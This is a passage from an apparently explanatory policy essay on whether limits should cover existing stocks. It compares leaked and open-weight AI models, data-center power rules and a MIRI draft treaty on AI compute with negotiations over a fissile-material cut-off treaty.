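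Computing power can grow even when electricity is limited. If the owner of a 100-megawatt data center replaces its chips with ones that do three times as much work per watt, its computing power triples without a new grid connection. Established operators can upgrade this way during a pause, but a newcomer without a connection cannot.

Texas could impose duties on existing data centers, because it knows where they are and they depend on the grid, but so far it has mostly chosen not to. A 2025 law requires large electricity users that connect after 31 December 2025 to accept being cut off in a grid emergency. It exempts older data centers, although cutting their power would relieve the grid just as much.

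### Weights that nobody can recall

In early 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of LLaMA, its language model. Within about a week somebody had posted them publicly. Meta sent takedown requests to websites that hosted copies, but people kept sharing the files. A developer that publishes weights deliberately has even less chance of withdrawing them.

The retirement rate $d$ in the exempt-share formula is zero for published weights, as it is for a bank's exempt base. The share of people using the old models will still fall if newer open models are better. But if a law stops developers from publishing newer weights, the old models will remain the best that anyone can download, and their share of open-weight use could stay at 100%. Programmers will also keep finding ways to make them more capable.

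The smaller the gap between open and closed models, the more capability a rule on new releases leaves in circulation. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open models trailed closed ones by 6–7 months in cyber capabilities. A year earlier, it had put the average gap on a broader index of capabilities at about three months. The two figures measure different things, so they do not show that the gap has widened.

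Even if every country banned new open releases today and every developer obeyed, anyone could still download a model that hacks nearly as well as the best closed models did half a year ago. If developers in one country kept publishing, the ban elsewhere would delay the spread of a new ability by only about half a year. Lawmakers who wait for a closed model to demonstrate a danger will probably be too late to keep it out of open models. New York's RAISE Act, for example, takes effect more than 18 months after the legislature first passed it, about three times the lag between closed and open models.

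Governments can still regulate the companies and people who handle the weights:

- **Hosts.** A model with a trillion parameters, stored at four bits each, takes up about 500 gigabytes, so running it takes at least seven H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Most users will rent that hardware or pay someone to run the model for them. A government could require hosts to identify customers, watch for misuse or stop offering a dangerous model.
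- **Distributors.** Model-sharing websites could have to remove a model or attach warnings and safety tools to it. This will not delete existing copies, but it makes the model harder to find for people who lack expertise.
- **Users.** A ban on a harmful use applies whatever the model's age. In 2025 the UK government introduced a bill that would also make it a crime to possess AI tools designed to create child sexual abuse images, so keeping an old copy would be illegal.

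These duties work better for large models than for small ones. A model that runs on a laptop needs no host, and the police will rarely know that someone has it. For small models, protecting the likely targets may be more useful, for example by fixing the software flaws that a model can find.

### Fissile material: new production or everything

Diplomats have argued for decades over whether an international limit should cover existing stocks. In 1993 the United Nations General Assembly called for a treaty to ban the production of *fissile material*, the highly enriched uranium and plutonium used in nuclear weapons. Two years later, the Canadian diplomat Gerald Shannon negotiated a mandate for the talks that let countries raise the question of existing stocks.

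The United States, Russia, Britain and France have stopped producing fissile material for weapons and want the proposed Fissile Material Cut-off Treaty to cover only future production. India, which still produces the material, takes the same position. Supporters argue that a production ban would cap the number of weapons anyone could build. Inspectors could verify it by monitoring the plants that enrich uranium and separate plutonium. They would have to reconstruct decades of incomplete records and look into military secrets to verify existing stocks. The countries with the largest stocks would probably refuse to join a treaty that covered them.

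Pakistan argues that a production ban would make its disadvantage against India permanent, and it has blocked the start of negotiations since 2009. A 2008 exemption from nuclear trade rules strengthened its objection by allowing India to import uranium for its power reactors and save its own for weapons. Several countries without nuclear weapons also want existing stocks included, arguing that a production ban would require almost nothing of countries that have already produced more than they need.

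The size of the stocks supports that argument. The International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent experts, estimates that the world has more than 1,200 tonnes of highly enriched uranium, enough for tens of thousands of weapons. Most of it is in Russia and the United States. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so almost none of the exempt material would disappear by itself. If there were no new production either, both $d$ and $g$ would be close to zero and the exempt share would stay near 100% indefinitely. Chips, by contrast, wear out, so the stock left by a ban on new ones would shrink over time.

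Still, a production ban could be better than no treaty, because it would stop the remaining producers from adding to their stocks. In 2010 Brazil proposed, as a compromise, a general treaty with two protocols, one for future production and one for existing stocks. Countries could then have agreed on the first without abandoning the second, but serious negotiations on either have yet to begin.

### A draft agreement that covers existing chips

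*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the most detailed draft of an AI agreement, treats existing chips and existing models very differently. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that campaigns to stop the development of AI far more capable than humans, published it in November 2025. It proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt dangerous AI development.

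The draft has no exemption for older chips. Countries would have to find every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s and move it into facilities that inspectors can monitor. They would also track newly made chips. The limit fits the draft's ban on training with more than $10^{24}$ FLOP, because an unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s running at 40% of its maximum speed would need about five years to perform that many operations.

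The draft treats existing models much more leniently than existing chips, because it aims to keep today's AI applications available. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 21 times as much compute as the draft would allow for a new model, but people could keep using existing models of that size. The draft also limits additional training after the main run to $10^{23}$ FLOP, which restricts how far developers could improve existing models. MIRI's researchers would cover existing chips, as Pakistan wants for fissile material, but their approach to models is closer to that of the nuclear powers, which want to limit only new production.

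This division exists because inspectors can count the chips in a building but can't find every copy of a published file. The trillion-parameter model in the earlier example would run on seven H100s, below the limit of 16, so anyone with a copy could keep using it outside the monitored facilities.

One objection is that the compute limit would not stay effective for long. If algorithmic efficiency doubles every nine months, then in a little over three years $10^{24}$ FLOP would achieve what GPT-4's training compute did. The draft therefore also bans research that would advance AI towards superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify. This ban is much harder to enforce than a limit on chips, since researchers can work on an algorithm with a notebook or a small computer, and many people would object to governments policing ideas.

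Opponents of AI pauses also warn of an "overhang", in which computing power builds up during a pause and allows a sudden jump when it ends. The draft is open to this objection because it would monitor chip production instead of ending it. If total computing power grew 2.5-fold a year during a three-year halt, developers would have nearly 16 times as much when training resumed. Negotiators could prevent this by also limiting chip production or by raising the training limit in small steps.

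MIRI's researchers acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement, and that new ways of developing AI could make it less effective. Delay also makes the inventory harder, because if the number of chips keeps growing at its recent rate, inspectors who start a year later will have about two and a half times as much computing power to find. Rehman wants the Commerce Department to be required to keep a record of where exported chips are, which would give inspectors a starting point even if no treaty were likely yet.
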